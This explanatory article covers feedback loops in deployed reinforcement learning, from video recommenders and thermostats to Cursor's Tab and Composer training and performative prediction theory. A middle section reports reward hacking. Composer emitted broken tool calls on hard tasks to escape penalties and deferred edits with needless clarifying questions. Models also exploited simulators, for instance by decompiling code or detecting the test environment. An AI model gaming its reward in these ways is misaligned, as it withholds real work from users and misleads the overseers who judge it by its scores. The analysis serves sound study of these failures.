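# How a reward specification creates control and behavioural feedback in deployed systems

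## What are control feedback and behavioural feedback?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a number called the *reward* that scores the result, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to collect higher rewards. Engineers have used it to run cooling systems in data centres, recommend videos and train chatbots. The *reward specification* is the full statement of how designers score a system, including how they measure the score and which data they keep or discard.

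A system of this kind that serves people forms two feedback loops with them. In *control feedback*, it observes what a person does, acts, and observes the response, all under a fixed rule. In *behavioural feedback*, the scored results of past actions change the rule itself. Both terms come from *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a University of California, Berkeley white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning. The paper also uses *exogenous feedback* for changes in the wider setting that a system causes but that its specification does not describe.

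### The video app

Gilbert and colleagues explain the basic vocabulary with an imaginary video app. A video starts playing as soon as the user opens the app. The user can swipe to skip it, and if they watch to the end, another one starts. The program only chooses which video comes next, and that choice is its *action*. Its *observations* are which videos the user has watched or skipped. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions.

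A designer could write the policy by hand. A simple version plays recent videos on whichever topic the user has most often watched to the end. But the user may get bored of that topic, and the app never learns whether the user would like topics it has not shown. Alternatively, the designer can fix only the general form of the policy, a function from viewing history to next video, and let an algorithm fill in the details. The designer then has to supply a reward, and total watch time is the natural choice. The algorithm tries out recommendations, records how long people watch, and shifts the policy towards choices that led to more watching. Some recommendations are *exploitation*, showing what has already worked, and others are *exploration*, showing something new to learn whether it works.

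Watch time here stands in for something much harder to measure, such as enjoyment. The white paper makes the same point about Twitter, whose users presumably are not trying to maximise their time on the site.

The *state* is the condition of the environment at a given moment, described fully enough to predict what happens next. For a self-driving car, position, velocity and the forces the car applies are enough. No such short list exists for a viewer, so the app uses the viewing history as an approximation. The *horizon* is how far into the future the algorithm counts rewards. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to the white paper, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) write the quantity to maximise as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, up to a final step H. H is the horizon, and the discount factor γ, which is at most 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a minute of watching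 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a minute now.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model to show why state and horizon matter. In the model, watch time equals the quality of the current video multiplied by the viewer's attention span. The attention span for the next video equals half the present one plus the quality of the current video. If the app always plays videos of quality 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If it then plays a single video of quality 0.5, watch time for that video drops to 1, a loss of 1. Attention span falls to 1.5 and recovers gradually, so watch time for the quality-1 videos that follow is lower by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125 and so on, which adds up to another loss of 1. An algorithm with a horizon of one video counts only the first loss, which is half the total. The equations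 are illustrative and do not come from data on real viewers, but they show how a reward can leave out a loss that the same reward would include over a longer horizon.

### Three kinds of feedback in a thermostat

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control engineering textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two systems connected so that each influences the other. One of its early examples is the thermostat, which Gilbert and colleagues also use to distinguish their three kinds of feedback.

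A thermostat works by control feedback. It measures the temperature, turns on the furnace when the room is too cold, and measures again after the heat has changed the room. Its rule stays the same throughout, yet it handles an unexpected cold snap. Cruise control works the same way, and so does a dosing schedule under which a doctor adjusts a drug to the patient's progress.

A smart thermostat has this loop and a second one, called behavioural feedback. It stores past temperatures and uses them to adjust its own settings, for instance to heat more aggressively in winter. The engineer now asks which method keeps the room closest to the target, instead of at what temperature the furnace should turn on. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a blog post on the same work, separates the two kinds of feedback by *episode*, meaning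 one complete run of a task. Control feedback happens within an episode and behavioural feedback across episodes. For the video app, one sitting would be a natural episode.

The split is older than this literature. In *Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, Bernhardsson and Åström draw an adaptive controller with "two loops", a regular feedback loop and a loop that adjusts the controller's parameters. They trace the early work to flight control between 1950 and 1970. They also describe "dual control", in which the controller disturbs the process on purpose to get better information about it, much as a recommender explores. Unlike an aircraft under autopilot, a recommender's users can acquire new tastes from the system.

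Exogenous feedback comes from changes that the thermostat's description of the world leaves out. Once smart thermostats are common, people may change their idea of a comfortable home. They may dress differently indoors or alter their daily habits, and a whole town's electricity load may shift. Some of these changes slowly affect the thermostat's temperature readings, through a process that no designer specified. Similarly, video creators may notice what a recommender promotes and turn to outrage or conspiracy theories to get attention.

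Gilbert and colleagues link each kind of feedback to an information channel and to a part of the specification. They use "specification" to cover actions, states and observations as well as rewards. In their table, the *agent* is the program that acts, the *environment* is the part of the world the designer has described to it, and the *domain* is the real setting, such as home heating or online video.

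| Kind of feedback | Channel | Effect on the dynamics | Part of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Agent–environment | Reaction | Actions |
| Behavioural | Explore–exploit (renamed policy–reward in *Reward Reports*) | Evaluation | Rewards |
| Exogenous | Environment–domain | Drift | States and observations |

The last column is only a rough guide, since control feedback needs observations as well as actions. States and observations are probably in the bottom row because a designer who chooses what to describe also chooses what to leave out. The new name for the behavioural channel is an improvement because many deployed systems never explore on purpose, yet their operators still change the policy based on scored results.

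### How the reward reaches the control loop

The table classes rewards as behavioural feedback, but they also affect the control loop indirectly, through the policy they select. Suppose the operators of the video app freeze its policy and delete the code that computes the reward. The app would go on choosing the same videos in the same situations, because a fixed policy needs only observations to produce an action. The reward influenced those choices only earlier, by determining which policy was selected.

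*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes a related point about neural networks. It argues that reward shapes a network's computations during training, but that we should not assume the trained network values or seeks reward. This may not apply to every system. A program that plans at run time by scoring possible futures does calculate something like a reward as it acts, though that calculation is just part of its policy.

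One measurement can nevertheless serve in both loops. In the video app, the viewing history records how much of each video the user watched. When the user skips a cooking video, the skip is an observation that changes what the app plays next. It is also part of the reward, where it counts against the policy that chose the video, and at the next update it may change what the app plays to everyone.

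### One specification, three kinds of feedback

In *Reward Reports*, Gilbert and colleagues argue that a single specification can involve all three kinds of feedback at once. They reason that no designer can fit everything that happens in a domain into one horizon and one precise reward. Some effects will always fall outside the specification, so a system with control and behavioural feedback will have exogenous feedback too. The paper does not test this argument experimentally, but it is hard to dispute for any system with many users.

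The paper's worked example is less convincing than its argument. It uses BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The control feedback runs through a language model with 175 billion parameters, which turns the conversation so far into a reply and takes the user's answer as part of its next input. An interface lets people flag biased or inappropriate replies, and Meta can use the flags to update the model, which is behavioural feedback. The paper cites Meta's plan to share data about the chatbot with other researchers as exogenous feedback, but that is a decision by the company, not a shift in the domain in response to the system. The paper also mentions the effects of chatbots on web search and on how people write, which fit its definition better.

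The claim covers more than reinforcement learning in the strict sense. In *supervised learning*, engineers train a model on examples with known answers so that it can predict the answer for new cases. Twitter, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat all matched content to users this way when the white paper appeared. Such a model might predict how long a given person will watch a given video. The prediction affects people only when a hand-written rule turns it into an action, for instance by playing the video with the highest predicted watch time. The model and the rule together make up a policy. People then watch or skip, and the company trains the next version of the model on the records. This retraining is behavioural feedback because scored results of past actions change the policy, although engineers may think of it as routine maintenance. The white paper's term for this arrangement is "human-driven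 RL". In systems like these, the reward specification is spread across the quantity the model predicts, the rule that ranks videos by it, and the decision about which viewings to log.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the feedback in automated decisions, such as lending and hiring, into five kinds. One of these, the "ML model feedback loop", runs through retraining and exists only if earlier decisions affect which data come in. For example, a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so its past approvals determine what the next model can learn. If the same records would have arrived whatever the model decided, retraining uses past data but creates no feedback loop. The video app meets the condition because it can only record people watching videos it has played.

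### Two misleading names

Behavioural feedback is the loop that revises a system's policy. The white paper calls this a "behavioral policy", where the technical literature says just "policy", because its readers in government already use that word for something else. "Behavioural" therefore refers to the behaviour of the system, not to clicks, skips and other behaviour by users. A user's skip may well supply data for the revision, but if the policy never changes, there is no behavioural feedback, however many skips the app records.

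The Center for Human-Compatible AI post uses "control" in "the control systems engineering sense", in which a controller acts on the current measurements of some process. In the video app, the program is the controller and the viewer is part of the process. Control feedback therefore does not mean that users are in control, and an app with no settings menu can have a great deal of it. A "not interested" button may give the user some influence, but it belongs to the control loop only if the policy takes the button presses as input.

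### Where the designer draws the line

*User adaptation* means any change in what people do, want or believe in response to a system. Whether a change is control feedback or exogenous feedback depends on what the designer included in the state. A thermostat whose state includes only temperature cannot represent a jumper, so the occupant's habit of wearing one is exogenous. If the designer adds a sensor or button that registers how warm people feel, the policy can respond to the jumper's effects.

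Whether boredom with a video feed counts as control feedback also depends on the algorithm's model. The toy model from Dean and colleagues includes attention span in the state, so an algorithm that uses it can account for how each video affects the viewer's appetite for the next. Many advertising systems use a simpler method, the *contextual bandit*, which observes a situation, picks an action and collects a reward, on the assumption that the action does not affect the next situation. Viewers still get bored, and Gilbert and colleagues write in the white paper's appendix that ignoring control feedback turns the environment's dynamics into exogenous feedback. Engineers then add rules by hand that favour novelty or diversity, so that recommendations do not become repetitive.

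Content creators usually fall outside the line as well. Dean and colleagues observe that most of the simulators researchers use to develop recommenders treat the available content as fixed, which leaves no room for creators to respond. Even viewers' minds can fall outside the line. The white paper attributes declines in mental health to exogenous feedback between feeds and users' "sense of self". The feeds record these users' clicks, but that record does not contain their sense of self. It may not even reveal a change in their interests because, as Pagan and colleagues point out, the time a person spends on an item depends on what the recommender suggested, whether or not the person's interests have changed.

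A designer could try to bring more of these effects inside the specification. *Reward Reports* accepts that control and behavioural feedback could cover a system's exogenous effects if the system could predict them, but doubts that this is possible in practice, because it would require rich observations and a long horizon. It also might not help the user. The white paper imagines a recommender with a longer horizon that detects when someone is about to log off and plays whatever is most likely to keep them there. The specification would then include the user's disengagement as something for the policy to prevent.

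## How does one reward produce both loops?

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and Tab is the part of it that guesses what a programmer will do next. When the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab may suggest an edit. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key or rejects it by typing on. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), a company blog post, gives a simplified version of the reward, the training formula and the length of the training cycle, which is more than most companies have published about a live system.

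Tab's control feedback runs through the file being edited, because an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code on which Tab bases its next suggestion. Its behavioural feedback runs through Cursor's servers, where the company turns acceptances and rejections into rewards, trains a new version of Tab on them and releases it to users. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day at the time, which gave Cursor plenty of acceptances and rejections to train on.

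Public knowledge of how the company trained Tab, and later its coding agent Composer, comes from its own staff and from a supplier that helped train Composer. They published their accounts before SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026) and before the editor became Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

### A reward that sets a threshold

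A wrong suggestion distracts the programmer. Sometimes no suggestion is likely to be right, because the code so far does not reveal what the programmer wants, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose the designers want a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jain's illustrative reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

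0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing the suggestion is positive exactly when p is above 25%. At 20%, it is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, so showing nothing is better. At 30%, it is 0.225 − 0.175 = 0.05, so showing the suggestion is better.

The same algebra works for any threshold c. With rewards of 1 − c for acceptance and −c for rejection, the expected reward is (1 − c)p − c(1 − p), which simplifies to p − c. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold, so rewards of 3, −1 and 0 also give a threshold of 25%.

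Training selects a policy for Tab that behaves roughly as if it followed this threshold, though nobody writes the threshold in as a rule. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used an explicit one. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that Copilot used a small separate model to score each situation on 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. An engineer can change a cut-off like that in one line of code, whereas changing c in Tab's reward affects its behaviour only through further training.

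Jain does not say why anyone would choose 25%. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a threshold from the programmer's time. Showing a suggestion costs the time needed to read it, plus any time spent waiting for it. If the programmer accepts it, they save the time they would have spent writing the code, minus the time they spend correcting the suggestion. Showing it pays off when

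p > (reading time + waiting time) / (writing time − correcting time)

If reading takes 5 seconds, acceptance saves 20 seconds and there is no wait, the threshold is 25%. In units of that 20-second saving, an accepted suggestion is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a rejected one is worth −0.25. These are Jain's numbers, so using the illustrative reward means assuming that reading a suggestion takes a quarter of the time a good one saves. No single figure can be right for every suggestion, since long ones take longer to read and may save more. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict reading time from usage records, but their best model explained only 13% of the variation, so they used the chance of acceptance alone.

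### Silence produces no ratings

The choice of c affects both what users see and what the next version can learn. A day's coding might include 400 moments, 100 each with a 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% chance of acceptance. A policy that follows the threshold perfectly would produce these results.

| Threshold c | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Rejected | Accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 300 | 110 | 190 | 37% |
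| 25% | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Raising the threshold increases the accept rate but reduces the number of accepted suggestions. A company that reported only the accept rate could make its product look better by showing fewer suggestions.

The "shown" column is also the number of ratings Cursor would collect. At a threshold of 50%, the next version learns from 100 suggestions, all from situations where acceptance was already likely. The reward of 0 for showing nothing doesn't indicate what the user would have done. Suppose Tab estimates a 20% chance of acceptance where the true chance is 40%. With c at 25%, it shows nothing and collects no evidence of the error. If it shows a suggestion because its estimate is too high, users reject the suggestion and training corrects the estimate, so excessive caution is likely to last longer than excessive confidence.

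Mozannar and colleagues studied records from 535 Microsoft programmers who saw 168,807 Copilot suggestions over two weeks. They found that they could have hidden about a quarter of the suggestions, about 95% of which programmers had rejected. They could check this only because Copilot had shown the suggestions. Once a system hides suggestions, nobody can tell from the logs which ones people would have accepted. The paper proposes a keyboard shortcut that overrides the decision to hide a suggestion, which would also recover some of the missing ratings.

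### The policy gradient

Tab does not go completely silent below the threshold, because training relies on some randomness in its choices. Cursor uses a *policy gradient* method, which lets the policy vary its actions, records the reward for each, and then makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Jain gives the formula:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)], with s drawn from P(s) and a drawn from π(a | s, θ)

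Here θ stands for the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The state s is the condition of the user's code, and P(s) is how often each state occurs. The policy π gives the probability of taking action a in state s, R is the reward for that action, and J is the average reward. The symbol ∇ means the direction in which to change the weights, and E means an average over many examples.

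For each logged suggestion, the algorithm calculates the change to the weights that would have made that suggestion more likely and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results. An accepted suggestion, with a reward of 0.75, pushes the policy towards doing the same again. A rejected one, with a reward of −0.25, pushes it away a third as strongly, and a reward of 0 has no effect.

A stripped-down case shows how this produces the threshold. Suppose a single weight controls the probability q of showing one particular suggestion, through the usual S-shaped logistic function. The formula then reduces to

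q(1 − q)(p − c)

Training raises q, the probability that Tab shows the suggestion, when p is above c and lowers it when p is below c. The speed of this change is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when Tab shows the suggestion half the time and about 0.01 when Tab shows it once in a hundred times. A policy that has nearly stopped making a useful suggestion therefore relearns it about 25 times more slowly than one that makes it half the time.

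The formula averages over actions drawn from the current policy, so Cursor needs *on-policy data*, meaning data from the same version of the policy that it is training. After an update, the log holds data from the previous version. If the new version has stopped making one type of suggestion and started making another, the log contains too many ratings of the old type and perhaps none of the new. Cursor gets fresh ratings by releasing the new version to users. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, and collect the data for the next step. Jain writes that most language model developers train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' ratings and release a new model every few months.

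The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of coding, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. That is an improvement for anyone annoyed by wrong suggestions. But Jain does not report the starting accept rate, or whether programmers worked faster or wrote better code.

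### What acceptance leaves out

Rewarding acceptance can favour suggestions that are too short. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model on the Copilot records to predict whether a programmer would accept a given suggestion. They then took 164 Python problems with known solutions, cut each solution off at every possible point, and checked which fragment the model rated highest. Ideally, the model would rate the whole solution highest. But when the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the top-rated fragment ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for over 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was a single *token*, a word or piece of a word.

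Their explanation is that the first line of a long suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion, so a system can earn more acceptances by offering code in small pieces. The evidence is only suggestive, because the model had learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with, and no programmer saw the fragments. Cursor's engineers seem to have anticipated something similar. Jain says the real reward is more complicated than the illustrative one and accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to show more suggestions. Cursor has not published the real reward.

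Acceptance also depends on the programmer and what they are doing. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or checking documentation. Mozannar and colleagues predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy using these labels, and 62% without them. In a study of its own users, Cursor reports that junior developers accept Tab's suggestions more often, while senior developers accept agents' edits more often. Even a rejected suggestion, which scores −0.25 under the illustrative reward, can be useful. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) gives the example of a suggestion with the wrong arguments that reminds the programmer of a function name they had forgotten.

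The published formula treats the code that users bring to Tab as fixed, because P(s), the distribution of states, does not depend on θ. In reality, an accepted suggestion changes the code, and with it the next state. The formula gives each suggestion only its own immediate reward, as a contextual bandit does. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75 even if the user then spends the afternoon tracking down a bug in it. The formula also gives no credit for steering users into states where they accept more suggestions, an incentive that can arise with a longer horizon. The real reward does allow for further suggestions, which may extend the horizon a little. Whatever the horizon, users' code changes between training cycles, and each new batch of data includes code that earlier versions of Tab wrote.

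### From keypresses to satisfaction

Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding agent. A user describes a change in plain language, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor extended Tab's training method to Composer. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so.

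This live training builds on a much larger stage of training in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real coding sessions. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explains that the model must already be good before live training can improve it, because people will not use a bad model and so will not generate any feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied the training infrastructure, adds that a simulator can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, whereas a real request produces only one attempt.

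Cursor can't tell from a single keypress whether an agent did a good job. Cassano mentions signals that a user was "happy or sad" with the output, but the interview doesn't include the details of the reward. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain two measures that Cursor uses in experiments. "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's code changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether the user was satisfied, counting a move to the next feature as a good sign and a pasted error report as a bad one.

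Cursor tested the live-trained version of Composer 1.5 in an *A/B test*, a live experiment that randomly gives users different versions of a system. The agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give sample sizes, margins of error or starting values. They also derive the training reward from user responses, so the test probably measured much the same things that training was meant to improve. The shorter delay is the easiest result to interpret, since users benefit from it whatever the reward contains.

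### Two ways for Composer to avoid a penalty

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the specified reward in a way the designers did not want. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases, both of which involve avoiding a penalty.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a *tool call*, a request in a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, as is common with malformed records. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

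Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a proper attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so training makes proper attempts at such tasks less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so other actions become more likely. These include broken calls, which are never penalised because Cursor's filter discards those examples before training. In the policy gradient formula, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. By filtering, Cursor had unintentionally given Composer an equivalent of Tab's option to show nothing. With these rewards, a broken call is better on average than a proper attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

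A policy gradient can teach the model this trick without the model understanding it. The model only has to have sometimes broken a call by chance on a hard task while its proper attempts at similar tasks drew penalties. Jackson and colleagues instead write that Composer "figured out" the trick and used it deliberately.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, the proper attempt at −0.4 is the better choice again. In this example, the scores for success and failure stay the same, and only the treatment of data that the company used to discard changes. A reward specification therefore has to include the rules for discarding data. An engineer who checked only the code that calculates rewards could have missed the problem.

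The Qwen Team (2026), which develops the Qwen language models, found another drawback of discarding bad examples in *The Verification Horizon*. The team trained a model to imitate recorded coding sessions in which people had marked each stretch of the agent's work as positive, neutral or negative. Ordinary imitation, which weighted every stretch equally, scored an average of 41.8% across three coding benchmarks. Leaving out the negative stretches reduced the score to 37.2%. The score was 44.4% when the negative stretches had 80% of the normal weight, but 35.1% when they had 50%. A method that trained the model away from the negative stretches beat ordinary imitation on all five benchmarks in the main comparison. The experiment had no live loop, so it does not reproduce Composer's trick, but it suggests that bad examples are worth keeping if the training method treats them as bad.

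In the other case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its score. If it asked a question instead, there was no code to penalise.

Cursor wanted Composer to ask some questions, since they help when a request is ambiguous. But according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant "the incentive never reverses". Tab's incentive reverses at c, because staying silent above that threshold gives up a positive expected reward. Composer's reward apparently had no such point. The post does not explain the quirk. A reward of 0 for questions would not produce it on its own, because confident edits would still have been worth making. Without intervention, Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function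 to stabilise the rate, but has not published the new version.

It is hard to tell from a single reply whether a question is evasive or useful. A useful question improves the edit that follows the user's answer, so the reward has to cover at least that edit. People also differ in how many questions they want. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's training methods, Robinson (2026) says that the company now tests when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision.

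### Do live users make cheating easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any stage from collecting the data to calculating the reward can have a flaw. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted hack works as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

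That condition is the weak point, because reward hacking occurs where the reward fails to capture what people want. Their examples support the argument only modestly. Cursor caught the excess questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and the post does not mention user complaints. Users may well have been annoyed by the broken tool calls, but the filter removed those examples and any reaction to them from the training data. The post does not say how Cursor discovered this problem. Heule and Katz describe automatic alerts for unusual rates of tool errors, which could reveal such a pattern without any complaints.

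Developers can catch cheating in simulators too, if they look for it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two hacks from simulated training. On one task the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and on another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both with automated monitoring tools. The Qwen Team checked the quality of its tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour, and the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. In all these cases the developers looked at something besides the reward, such as the steps the agent took, which they can do with or without live users.

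Training with live users has some advantages over simulation. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cassano says that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and try out tricks there. Training on real sessions avoids this mismatch between simulation and real use. The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful judges of whether an agent has done what they wanted, and relatively hard to fool, although it regards every measure of their intent as a proxy.

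The argument is most convincing for failures that users can see, provided that their reactions reach the training data or someone at the company. Users can easily notice a needless question but may miss a hidden bug, and an edit that contains one can stay in the codebase and count as a success under Keep Rate. Live detection also affects customers. Dzhulgakov notes that a failed attempt in the product gives a real person a bad experience, whereas one in a simulator wastes some computing time. The feedback also covers only a short period. Composer usually receives it within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that surfaces the following week comes too late for a five-hour training cycle.

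## What happens when a system is retrained on data it caused?

Cursor and the operators of the video app both retrain their models on data that earlier versions helped to produce. With repeated retraining, the system and its users might settle into a stable state, swing back and forth, or keep moving in one direction. Researchers have worked out conditions for each outcome, mostly in theory and simulation.

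The main theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, if a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts they are likely to default, the high rate makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself less accurate. In an example from *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam there.

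### Stable points and optimal points

In supervised learning, engineers look for the model with the lowest average *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions that works like a reward with the sign reversed. The standard theory assumes the data would be the same whichever model a company released. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. D(T) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters T.

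*Repeated retraining* means repeatedly releasing a model, collecting the resulting data, and replacing the model with the one that has the lowest loss on that data. A *performatively stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it already has the lowest loss on the data it produces. A *performatively optimal point* is the model with the lowest loss when each candidate is scored on the data it would produce. Engineers can test for stability with the data they have, but to find the optimal point they also need to know how people would respond to models they have never released.

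Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which could equally be a video app. Suppose X is +1 for viewers who like cooking and −1 for everyone else. The app predicts that a viewer will finish a cooking video with probability 1/2 + TX. The true probability is

1/2 + mX + eTX

Here m reflects the difference in taste between the groups, and e is the strength of the app's influence. For instance, the app might display videos more prominently when it predicts that a viewer will finish them. Let m be 0.1 and e be 0.2.

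If T starts at 0, the app predicts 50% for everyone, but 60% of cooking fans finish the video, so retraining sets T to 0.1. With the new predictions, 62% of fans finish, so the next round sets T to 0.12, and later rounds to 0.124 and 0.1248. Each round replaces T with m + eT, and the values converge to m/(1 − e), which is 0.125. At that value, the app's prediction for fans matches the share who finish, 62.5%.

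Now let the loss be the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the viewer finishes and 0 otherwise. The average loss is 1/4 − 2mT + (1 − 2e)T², which is lowest when T = m/(1 − 2e), or about 0.167.

| | Stable point | Optimal point |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Predicted chance that a fan finishes | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Actual chance | 62.5% | 63.3% |
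| Loss due to chance in what viewers do | 0.2344 | 0.2322 |
| Loss due to wrong probabilities | 0 | 0.0011 |
| Total loss | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |

The optimal model overstates fans' chance of finishing by more than three percentage points, yet it has the lower loss. Its exaggerated predictions push fans' chance of finishing up to 63.3% and everyone else's down to 36.7%. Moving these probabilities further from 50% makes people more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the prediction errors raise it. The loss does not measure whether anyone is better off watching more or fewer cooking videos.

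Retraining also changes viewers in this example, since only 60% of fans would finish the video without the app's influence. But each round of retraining treats the latest data as fixed and does not search for a model that would produce more convenient data. An optimiser that accounts for its own influence, such as one with a long horizon, might find such a model.

### When does retraining settle?

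Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The paper measures this shift as the average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness* constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The *strong convexity* constant γ is the least that the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If γ is small, the loss is nearly flat there, and a slight change in the data can move the lowest point a long way.

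The proof tracks how the distance between two models changes over one round of retraining. If the models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβd, which moves its lowest point by at most εβd/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round therefore brings the models closer together. In the cooking example, β and γ are both 2 and ε equals e, so every round leaves a fifth of the remaining distance. For instance, one round moves T from 0.1 to 0.12, which reduces its distance from the stable point from 0.025 to 0.005.

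A second result limits the distance between stable and optimal points to 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. The two are therefore close if people respond only weakly to a model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that in general they can be far apart.

Retraining may never settle if people's outcomes jump when a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A model that predicts 0 produces an outcome of 1, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. The outcome then becomes 0, so the next retraining changes the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

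Thresholds are common in practice. A school might offer extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. A tiny change in the score can then decide whether a student gets help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that graduation rates jump at such a cut-off, so the assumption of limited sensitivity fails in at least one real setting.

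Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on 18,357 real records from a public credit dataset. They simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula, which assumed that applicants would adjust three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could adjust only a little, and diverged when they could adjust a lot. Only the smallest sensitivity they tried, 0.01, met the theory's condition for convergence. A variant that takes one small training step per round also converged at small sensitivities, although none of these met its own, stricter condition. Meeting these conditions guarantees convergence, but retraining can also converge without them.

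Most of the field's evidence is of this mixed kind. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that few papers run real-world experiments. A company that has released one model sees only the response to that model, and loan applicants may take years to change their finances before they apply again.

### Newer theory on retraining

Past the convergence threshold, even finding a stable point can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, the problem can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient general method exists for finding one.

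Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. In one version of their method, the operator retrains on all past data and then picks at random among the models trained so far. In the threshold example, a model that starts at 0 then predicts 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. Farina and Perdomo prove that such a mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the data the mixture produced.

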